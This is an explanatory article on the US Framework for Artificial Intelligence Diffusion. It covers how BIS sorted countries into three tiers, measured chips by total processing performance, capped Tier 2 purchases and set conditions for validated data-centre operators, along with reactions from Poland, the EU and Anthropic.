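# Tiered export limits on advanced AI chips and the proposal to lower the threshold for Tier 2 countries

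## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the Diffusion Rule. It sorted every country into one of three tiers and limited the supply of advanced AI chips to each. Close US partners in Tier 1 could buy almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries in Tier 3 could buy almost nothing. Most countries were in Tier 2, where a single buyer could import the computing power of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was among those who proposed lowering that threshold to reduce smuggling. The rule never took practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, amid protests from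 industry and allied governments, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

The tiers relied on older tools, most of which are still in use: a licensing system, a unit for measuring chips and a set of country lists.

### Licences, presumptions and exceptions

An export licence is permission from BIS to send a controlled item to a given recipient. BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover shipments from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which goods change hands inside a foreign country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur may therefore need a BIS licence to pass a server to another firm in the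 same city. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Commerce alone investigates violations and enforces the rules, in both civil and criminal cases.

Under a licence requirement, an exporter must apply for permission to ship, and the regulations state in advance how officials will review the application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption, and a "policy of denial" leaves almost no chance of approval. The Diffusion Rule used two of these standards for each Tier 2 country. Officials would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation and would then apply a policy of denial, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions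 on AI Technologies* (2025).

BIS sets how it reviews license applications separately from which goods need a license, so it can loosen or tighten a control without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

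A licence exception lets exporters ship goods without applying for a licence if they meet stated conditions. One example is Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in October 2023 for consumer-grade chips and weaker data-centre chips. An exporter using it needed a written purchase order and, for a sale to China, had to notify BIS beforehand. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to object. Sales to most other countries on the relevant lists required no notice. Exceptions reduce paperwork for exporters and the government, but unless an exception requires prior notice, no official examines the buyer before the goods leave. The Tier 2 threshold was a condition of such an exception, so critics of the threshold worried about who might be using the exception.

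### Why American law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Many go straight from Asian factories to Asian data centres. A control that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of this trade.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if its production relied on certain US technology. A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which a "major component" is such a product. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine built on US technology is enough to bring a foreign factory's output under the rule. Because advanced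 chip factories depend on American tools, the rule in practice covers nearly every leading AI chip.

The rule also has a destination test, which is met when the exporter knows that the item is going to a place or company within the rule's scope. In 2023 that scope covered a list of countries, plus companies operating anywhere in the world that were headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In 2025 the Diffusion Rule replaced the list with "worldwide" to support its country tiers. BIS later rescinded the tiers but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the worldwide scope.

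### Total processing performance

To limit chips by quantity, a regulator needs a unit that treats one large chip and several small ones alike. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which it defined in the October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks' computation consists largely of these operations. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each one as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the datasheet figure in teraFLOPS or TOPS (trillions of operations per second). The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied.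 Multiplying by it puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 TPP with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

BIS counts only "dense" performance toward a chip's TPP. It disregards sparsity, a technique that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros in the data. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them yields.

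The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832, and the 16-bit figure is almost the same. For a server with eight of the newer B200 chips, Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, or 9,000 trillion per chip. Multiplying that by 4 gives each B200 a TPP of 36,000.

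Sources imply different TPP values for the B300. A commonly used value of 60,000 dates from the chip's announcement, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* gave its dense 4-bit performance as 15 petaFLOPS. Nvidia's specification for the eight-chip server gives a total of 108 petaFLOPS, or 54,000 TPP per chip, which is the better figure for that server.

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | H100-equivalents |
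|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300, eight-chip server | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| B300, as announced | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

The last column converts TPP to a number of H100s, the unit used in most of the policy debate. The legal threshold for a Tier 2 buyer was 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A buyer of newer chips would reach the same limit with far fewer chips. Nvidia's preliminary figures for its next generation, Rubin, include 17.5 petaFLOPS of dense 8-bit performance per chip, which is 140,000 TPP, or nearly nine H100s.

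TPP is a legal measure and only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. It leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal in training. It can also overstate an improvement. When Nvidia announced the B300, Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the gain in 4-bit speed extended to the longer formats. The answer doesn't affect TPP, which uses the highest value across formats, but it matters to a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits.

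### The control line

BIS gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number. For the most powerful AI chips this is 3A090.a, and a chip falls under it in either of two cases:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its "performance density" is 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it in 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the limits by linking together a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. A chip with 1,600 TPP reaches the density threshold if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. A chip with 4,700 TPP would need an area of more than 790 square millimetres to stay below the threshold, which is close to the largest size that chipmakers can print in one piece. Even then, it would fall under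 a second category, 3A090.b, which covers less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models.

Servers and circuit boards that contain a controlled chip have a parallel classification, 4A090, so a chip remains controlled when it is mounted in a larger machine. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from 3A090 if they stay under 4,800 TPP. The H100 has more than three times that TPP, and the B200 more than seven times. No data-centre chip of interest to a leading AI developer is only slightly above the threshold, so disputes about the Diffusion Rule were about quantities and destinations rather than which chips to control.

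### From China to wider country groups

The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022 and applied to China. BIS required a licence for advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment used to make the chips. BIS said it feared that the Chinese military and security services would use AI to design weapons, including nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and to carry out mass surveillance.

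A year later BIS concluded that the 2022 controls were too easy to get around. Some chips just outside the 2022 definition could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. There were also credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, or had used and operated data centres outside China. In response, the October 2023 rule, effective from 17 November, added the new TPP and density limits and changed the geographic scope of the controls in two ways.

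BIS extended the licence requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to countries on three of its existing lists. Country Group D:1 contains countries of national security concern, D:4 those of missile technology concern, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. Many countries are on more than one list. The extension went well beyond US adversaries. At the time, D:1 included Vietnam, and D:4 included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Countries that were also in Group A:5 or A:6, which cover allies and partners given easier terms, remained exempt.

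The requirement was mild for the newly covered countries, because BIS would generally presume approval for buyers there. It reserved the presumption of denial for Macau, the D:5 countries and companies based in those places. The requirement let the government review each sale in advance in places from which it suspected chips were moving on to China.

The other change was the headquarters test. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company is located. They therefore need a licence to send these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore or Germany. BIS restated the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Because the test depends on corporate structure, it offers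 much less protection against an independent foreign firm that buys chips and secretly resells them, or that keeps the chips and rents their use to a Chinese customer. In 2023 BIS asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules for such rentals, including requirements to identify their customers, but it did not yet impose any.

BIS clarified the rules in April 2024. In October it began allowing data centres abroad to get advance approval to receive chips in return for security commitments. In December it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, which TPP does not measure.

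### From small numbers to large ones

These measures were all meant to deny certain buyers any advanced chips, because BIS had judged that a hostile military or intelligence service could use even a small number. The Diffusion Rule kept that policy for China and the other embargoed countries and added a different one for everyone else, based on how developers train the largest AI models.

Training frontier models takes very large clusters of chips. In the preamble to the rule, BIS observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models several times each year and planned to build clusters many times larger than any then in existence by the end of the decade. BIS saw little danger in a few hundred chips at a university or a bank, but it was concerned that someone might divert chips from a cluster large enough to produce a frontier model, or steal the finished model. It held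 that some risk of this existed even in an allied country with strong export controls. It therefore proposed to require a licence for 3A090.a chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions based on destination and quantity.

The Tier 2 exception was meant to allow far less computing power than a frontier training run needs, and a rough calculation indicates that it did at the time. The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of unpublished AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 1,700 H100s about eleven months, even if they ran without pause at their full rated 8-bit speed, which no real training run achieves.

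BIS argued against stricter limits, saying that foreign companies would find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. It also placed no new restrictions on using finished models remotely through applications and programming interfaces. According to BIS, a Tier 2 country would be able to develop any model short of the frontier.

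Once the rules capped quantities as well as blocking sales, BIS needed more information. To refuse a sale to a Chinese company, it must establish who the buyer is, but to hold a buyer in India or Brazil to an annual limit, it must also know how much that buyer has already received from every other supplier. For small orders, the Diffusion Rule left that count to the buyer, who had to certify to each exporter that its total purchases from all sellers were still under the limit.

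## How countries were sorted into three tiers

For the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the United States and 18 partners in a supplement headed "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", and this list became known as Tier 1. For Tier 3, BIS used its existing Country Group D:5 list and added Macau. It defined Tier 2 as every other destination, so the tier included countries with little in common. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) pointed out that Poland shared the tier with Mongolia and Nigeria.

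| Tier | Members | Terms for large orders of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No licence, if the buyer's ultimate parent was also in Tier 1 and the buyer signed a certification |
| 2 | All other destinations | Licence, with a presumption of approval up to the country cap and a policy of denial after that |
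| 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela and Burma | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. The government had to have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would be able and inclined to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. In explaining its controls on model weights, BIS lists the same 19 countries but gives a different second criterion, that companies there would use AI for activities with "significant economic benefits". A country could easily meet one version of the second criterion but not the other. The rule contains no scores, minimum standard or findings about individual countries.

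### Where the buyer was and who owned it

A buyer's treatment depended on where it was located and where its ultimate parent company was headquartered. If BIS had looked only at location, a company from a Tier 2 or Tier 3 country could have opened a subsidiary in Paris and bought chips under the rules for France. To buy without a licence under the main Tier 1 exception, a company had to be located in a Tier 1 country, and neither it nor its ultimate parent could be headquartered outside Tier 1.

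A French firm in France met both conditions, so it could buy any number of H100s without a licence once it had signed the certification described below.

A Chinese-owned firm in France failed the headquarters test, so it could not use the Tier 1 exception. Nor could it use the small-order exception, which excluded companies with a parent in Tier 3. It needed a licence for even one data-centre chip, and BIS would presume denial. The Diffusion Rule had moved this headquarters test, in force since 2023, to a different section of the regulations. When BIS declined in May 2025 to enforce the rule, exporters could not tell whether the older test had lapsed too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS confirmed in its 2026 guidance that the test still applied.

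An American company in India met the headquarters requirement for the Tier 1 exception but not the location requirement. It could use the small-order exception but needed a licence for anything larger. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, took the rule to mean that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval because the company's headquarters were in a Tier 1 country. But another paragraph of the rule applied the country cap to any export to a Tier 2 destination, and BIS stated in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips licensed to a company without validated end user status would count against the host country's cap. The American company's chips would therefore have used up part of India's allowance. It is unclear whether BIS would have refused the company a licence once the allowance was gone.

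Access to controlled model weights depended more on where a company's parent was headquartered than on where the company operated. An American firm in India could receive the weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met certain security standards, but an Indian company at the same location could not.

### What Tier 1 buyers had to certify

The main Tier 1 exception was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). Before the first shipment, the company that would own the chips had to sign a certification that it would not transfer them to any user, or for any use, that US export rules prohibit. It also had to agree not to transfer them to a company located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission.

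The owner also promised not to rent the chips, without permission, to a company from outside Tier 1 for training a model large enough to fall under the new weight controls. This kept Tier 2 developers from getting around the limits on buying chips by renting them in a Tier 1 country for frontier training. A French cloud provider could still rent chips to a Polish start-up that wanted to train a smaller model or run a finished one.

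The buyer signed a certification once, and the seller then had to state in writing with each shipment that it was using the exception. The seller had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a total of at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Even then the rule required no approval, so the Tier 1 system relied on the buyer's word and the threat of penalties for breaking it.

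### The split in the European Union

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1 and 17 were in Tier 2. The 17 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined since 2004. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2, including Poland and the three Baltic states.

The European Commission objected to the rule on 13 January 2025, the day the United States announced it (Agence Europe, *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden*, 2025). In a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two commissioners argued that it was in America's economic and security interest for the EU to buy advanced chips "without limitations". They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration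 and planned to raise them with the next administration.

The split was awkward for the EU's single market. A German company that had bought chips under AIA would have needed BIS's permission to resell them to a Polish one, although goods otherwise move freely between the two countries. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) called the division inconsistent with the common market in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the research firm Rhodium Group made the same criticism in *Silent Saboteurs*. EU authorities and AI developers also feared for plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

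Poland protested its placement in the second tier. On 15 January, Jakub Wiśniewski, a deputy foreign minister, expressed concern to the US ambassador, and the American side promised further technical and political consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025). Poland's embassy in Washington asked why the country had been placed there, according to the Polish news agency PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. It seems to have got no answer. In a March interview reproduced on Froggyweb, Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, said the outgoing administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason".

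Poland had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, according to PISM, a tenth of what the country cap would allow through 2027. Standerski complained that the policy would be a problem "in the longer term", Brussels Signal reported in *Not such close allies* (2025). Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the policy to mean that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

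By May, when Washington was abandoning the rule, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, was calling the affair "a storm in a teacup". PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reports that he told an interviewer the quota had been "five times more than we need" but the categories had annoyed Poland. His remark suggests that Poland objected mostly over status and future plans. Few Polish buyers, if any, would have run short of chips in 2025.

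### Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf

BIS did not explain these placements either, but think tanks suggested reasons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, discussed most of the placements in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. It pointed to Switzerland's neutrality and to India's history of nonalignment, despite India's growing strategic and trade ties with the United States. It described countries in South-East Asia, which includes Singapore, and US partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were major investors in AI but did not belong to the Western intelligence-sharing network.

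The United States had required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2023, partly because of their ties with China. The Emirati AI company G42 obtained Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), US officials found such bargaining too slow to repeat country by country and wanted a standard procedure instead.

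Tier 2 was in some respects an improvement for the Gulf states. Buyers there would no longer have needed a licence for small orders, and CSIS expected the UAE, which Washington had been watching closely, to welcome the clearer rules. But the tier tightened the rules for Poland, a NATO ally that had faced no general licence requirement for these chips before.

### Do the criteria explain the placements?

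The first criterion, measures against diversion, fits the Gulf and South-East Asia reasonably well. It is harder to apply inside the EU, whose members share one regulation on exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), though some national authorities may enforce it better than others. CSIS supposed that BIS had used an unofficial "secondary filter", favouring partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled America's. That could explain why Germany was in Tier 1 and Greece was not, but it is a guess about BIS's reasoning, and the rule contains no evidence that Portugal, say, was laxer than Ireland.

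Chips were also smuggled through Tier 1, the group of countries that BIS considered low-risk. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. The chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $225 each, so they were not leading AI processors.

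The second criterion is too loose to test properly. If it means a strong AI industry, Israel, India and Singapore have better claims than New Zealand. If it means firm alignment with US foreign policy, the exclusion of Poland and the Baltic states is strange. PISM also questioned the omission of Israel and Switzerland.

Other explanations cover part of the list:

- **Alliances and supply chains.** Carnegie Endowment described Tier 1 as the Five Eyes intelligence partners, countries with key roles in making AI hardware, and close NATO allies. That covers every member except Ireland, but it leaves open why Spain counted as a close ally and Poland did not.
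- **Policy towards China.** The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the 18 as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China. Lithuania had done so at some cost, having faced Chinese trade pressure since 2021 over its ties with Taiwan, and it was in Tier 2.
- **Neutrality.** This might account for Switzerland and Austria, but Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in Tier 1.

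The rule's defenders mostly discussed how it was drafted and what it targeted. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo conceded on 13 January that "this is very hard, and no rule is perfect", according to Export Compliance Daily. She said her department had taken care to consult industry and members of Congress, while Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, pointed to eight months of work between agencies. Raimondo also stressed that the rule was aimed at the largest computing clusters and the most advanced models, as reported in Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025).

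A White House official argued to reporters that Tier 2 would help many of the countries in it. Some had waited a long time for licences, "whether that's 64 chips or, you know, 2,000 chips", and small orders would no longer need a licence (Defense One, 2025). Carnegie also expected limited effects for most countries, since few had both the ambition and the means to build very large data centres. These are fair points about how much a Tier 2 placement would hurt, but they don't explain why any particular country was placed there.

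Sullivan came closer to an explanation in remarks reported by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I* (2025). He said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States or "the jurisdiction of close allies", and prevent it from moving abroad as chip and battery production had. If the aim was to concentrate frontier training in a few places, BIS had a reason to keep the list short and could leave out a trustworthy country without finding fault with it. That would explain why Poland had difficulty getting an answer, though this aim is different from the two tests BIS published.

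### Changing tier

The rule set out no way for a Tier 2 country to reach Tier 1. BIS could amend the list at any time, but it published no application procedure and no standard for a government to meet. It promised to review the size of the chip allocations each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but not the membership of the tiers.

A Tier 2 government could secure a country cap of up to double the default by giving the United States security assurances, but the country would have remained in Tier 2. BIS reserved a second paragraph of the Tier 1 supplement for such countries, and that paragraph was still empty in the version dated 25 February 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025). Individual companies could also seek approval as validated end users, which did not change their home country's tier.

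Poland therefore lobbied for promotion to Tier 1. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February. Standerski said in the March interview that Poland had "a big chance" of promotion and that consultations on the rule would run until 15 May. PISM recommended that the EU's Tier 2 members campaign together.

In its comment to BIS dated 29 April 2025, Anthropic supported keeping the rule in force but suggested that countries with "robust and established" data-centre security and technology controls should be able to move tiers and obtain more chips. It wrote that one way to do this would be for Tier 2 governments to sign agreements with the United States that set out their measures against smuggling.

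Anthropic wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign a government-to-government agreement before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and against remote use of the chips by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic noted that the rule already provided for agreements between governments, so BIS could have built on that provision.

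The proposal is attractive because a government can change its export controls and inspect its data centres, but can do little about a reputation for neutrality or about not being in the Five Eyes. However, Anthropic only sketched the proposal, without defining "robust" or saying whether a successful country would get full Tier 1 terms. It recommended that the four-agency End-User Review Committee choose a lower threshold for small orders, but did not say who should decide which countries move up.

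## Country caps and approved data-centre operators

A company in a Tier 2 country could buy about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception. To own more, it needed either a licence or advance approval as a validated end user. Validated end users were data-centre operators that could receive chips without separate licences in return for security commitments. The company could also rent computing power from an American or allied cloud company that held such approval and had built a data centre in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a different limit for each route and counted only licensed sales against the country's cap.

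| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Counted against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Buyers with no base or parent in Tier 3 | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to double with a government agreement | Yes |
| National validated end user | Companies from outside Tier 3, approved for one country at a time | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | No |
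| Universal validated end user | Companies headquartered in Tier 1 | At most 25% of the company's computing power outside Tier 1 and 7% in any one Tier 2 country; US companies had to keep at least 50% at home | No |

### Licensed sales under the country cap

Every Tier 2 country had the same cap of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, whether it was India or Malta. That many H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion, according to CSIS. The cap was a total for 2025 through 2027, and the presumption of approval ended once a country reached it. A country that reached the cap in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more licensed chips, unless its government negotiated an increase.

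BIS counted chips against a country's cap when it licensed them. An applicant had to supply a purchase order or a firm contract, and the licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Both rules made it harder for a company to claim part of the cap for chips it might never buy. But BIS did not reserve shares for particular buyers, so a few large early orders could have used up a country's cap. BIS planned to publish running totals online so that companies could see how much of the cap was left.

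Chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward the limits. Rhodium Group pointed out that chips below the control line, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either. Chips stopped counting if they broke down, went missing, moved elsewhere or changed hands. Excluding missing chips was odd in a rule meant to prevent diversion, because it left room under the limits to import more.

If a country's government gave security assurances, its cap could rise to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 100,000 high-end chips. The rule did not specify which assurances would be enough, or what would qualify a country for a 40% increase rather than the full 100%. A company could start the process by asking for more than the cap in its licence application and naming the foreign officials Washington should negotiate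 with.

### National validated end users

The Diffusion Rule split BIS's existing approval programme for data centres into national and universal versions. National approval covered one country, so a company had to apply again to operate in a second. The owner of the chips applied, and if a different company ran them, that company needed its own approval.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 as an example of a firm that might apply. A smaller American cloud company could also have sought national approval for a single country, because the rule did not reserve this route for Tier 2 companies.

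BIS set a ceiling on the computing power that each approved company could have installed in each country, and raised it every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit (million TPP) | H100-equivalents | Default country cap as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 125% |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 83% |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 62% |
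| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 42% |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 29% |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 23% |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 18% |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 16% |

Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each up to the full limit. Three of them could have installed the equivalent of 960,000 H100s by 2027 in a country whose cap was about 50,000. The cap therefore applied only to sales to buyers that BIS had not vetted, and the rule set no ceiling on a country's total computing power. Only countries without a validated end user would have been held to a fraction of the computing power of a single top US company, although The Diplomat argued that the rule would do this to most countries.

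Applicants had to meet guidelines set out in 19 numbered paragraphs. Their data centres had to match the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standards for unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet their staff and keep a chain of custody for chips in transit. BIS gave them until 15 January 2026 to meet the main data-centre, cybersecurity and personnel standards.

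The supply-chain conditions mainly targeted China. An applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or certain networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3, or on equipment that the US telecoms regulator lists as a security risk. The applicant could have no ties, including joint research, to organisations that US rules class as military or military-intelligence end users, and it had to disclose most Chinese shareholdings.

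Once approved, an operator had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, facility by facility. National operators also had to list their customers. They had to explain in their applications how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a chip that had moved to another country would take longer to respond.

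The rule was inconsistent about whether national approval required an agreement between governments. The section on applications allowed officials to seek assurances from the host government before granting approval. The guidelines made companies from Tier 2 eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement", and let BIS revoke approval if either government withdrew from it. On the stricter reading, a well-run company could have failed to qualify because its government had not reached a deal with Washington.

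CSIS expected the process to be harder for Tier 2 companies than for the large American cloud companies, which already had compliance departments and much of the required security. Many operators in Tier 2 had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheaper, and replacing it would be costly and technically complex. Delay was also a risk, because developers usually borrow to build data centres and have to repay the loans even if the racks are not full. CSIS predicted that many owners would lease their buildings to Tier 1 cloud companies rather than wait for approval.

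### Universal validated end users

A company headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for universal approval, which allowed it to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days and could not add conditions beyond the published guidelines. BIS had no such target for national applications and could impose further requirements depending on the country. An approved universal operator had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a data centre in a new location.

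BIS limited these companies by share, not by quantity. It added up the TPP of all the advanced AI chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide. The company could place no more than 25% of that total outside Tier 1, with no more than 7% in any one country. A US company also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States.

An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. A French company of the same size would have faced the same limits in Tier 2 but would not have had to keep any chips in France.

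Because the limits were percentages, a company that built more data centres in Texas could also build more in Malaysia. The industry as a whole was already within these proportions. CSIS cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and more than three-quarters was in Tier 1. Individual companies could still exceed the limits. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7% limit.

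Rhodium Group observed that a Tier 2 country could get around the cap through a universal operator. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its guidance on the rule that chips sent to either kind of validated end user would not count towards the country's allocation. But a universal operator's chips would belong to a foreign company, which could decide whom to serve and at what price. That might satisfy a bank or a hospital that only needed computing power, but not a government that wanted its own AI infrastructure.

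### A data centre with 100,000 chips

A data centre with 100,000 H100s would have a combined TPP of 1,583 million, about twice the default cap for a Tier 2 country.

Licences alone would have covered half of the project's roughly 100,000 H100s. If the government had secured the full 100% increase, the cap would have risen to 1,580 million TPP, or about 99,800 H100s, and the owner could have bought the last 200 or so under the small-order exception. But the project would have used up the whole national allowance, and BIS would have refused licences to every other company in the country until 2028.

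A local company with national approval could have installed 99,956 of the 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, when it would have reached its limit, and the other 44 from January 2026. None of them would have counted against the country's cap. The company would first have needed to pass the security review and remove its Chinese equipment, and its government might have needed an agreement with Washington.

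A universal operator could place at most 7% of its worldwide computing power in the country, so it would have needed to own the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s to build the 100,000-chip data centre alone. Only the very largest cloud companies could have done so. Two companies half that size could each have placed 50,000 chips in the country, because the limit applied to each company separately.

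Even with a doubled cap, a government that wanted local ownership would therefore have had good reason to seek national approval for the operator. Of these options, only national approval allowed local ownership of the chips and left the country cap free for other buyers.

### Why BIS chose these quantities

BIS intended the country cap to keep Tier 2 buyers from reaching the AI frontier, but it did not define the frontier in that part of the rule. CSIS takes it to be 10²⁶ training operations, a level that BIS described as the next generation and used as the threshold for its controls on model weights. That is about ten times the 10²⁵ operations that CSIS gives for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

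The cap alone would not have stopped a country from training a model with 10²⁶ operations. At their full rated 8-bit speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations a second and would reach 10²⁶ in twelve days. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic for a training run, they would take about a month. The rule's licence review policy did not ban training such a model, although BIS could attach conditions to a licence.

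The cap could make a frontier training run unlikely because all the unvetted buyers in a country had to share it. One developer would have needed nearly all of the country's licensed chips in a single cluster to get those training times. The compute used for frontier training was also growing, while the cap stayed the same until 2028.

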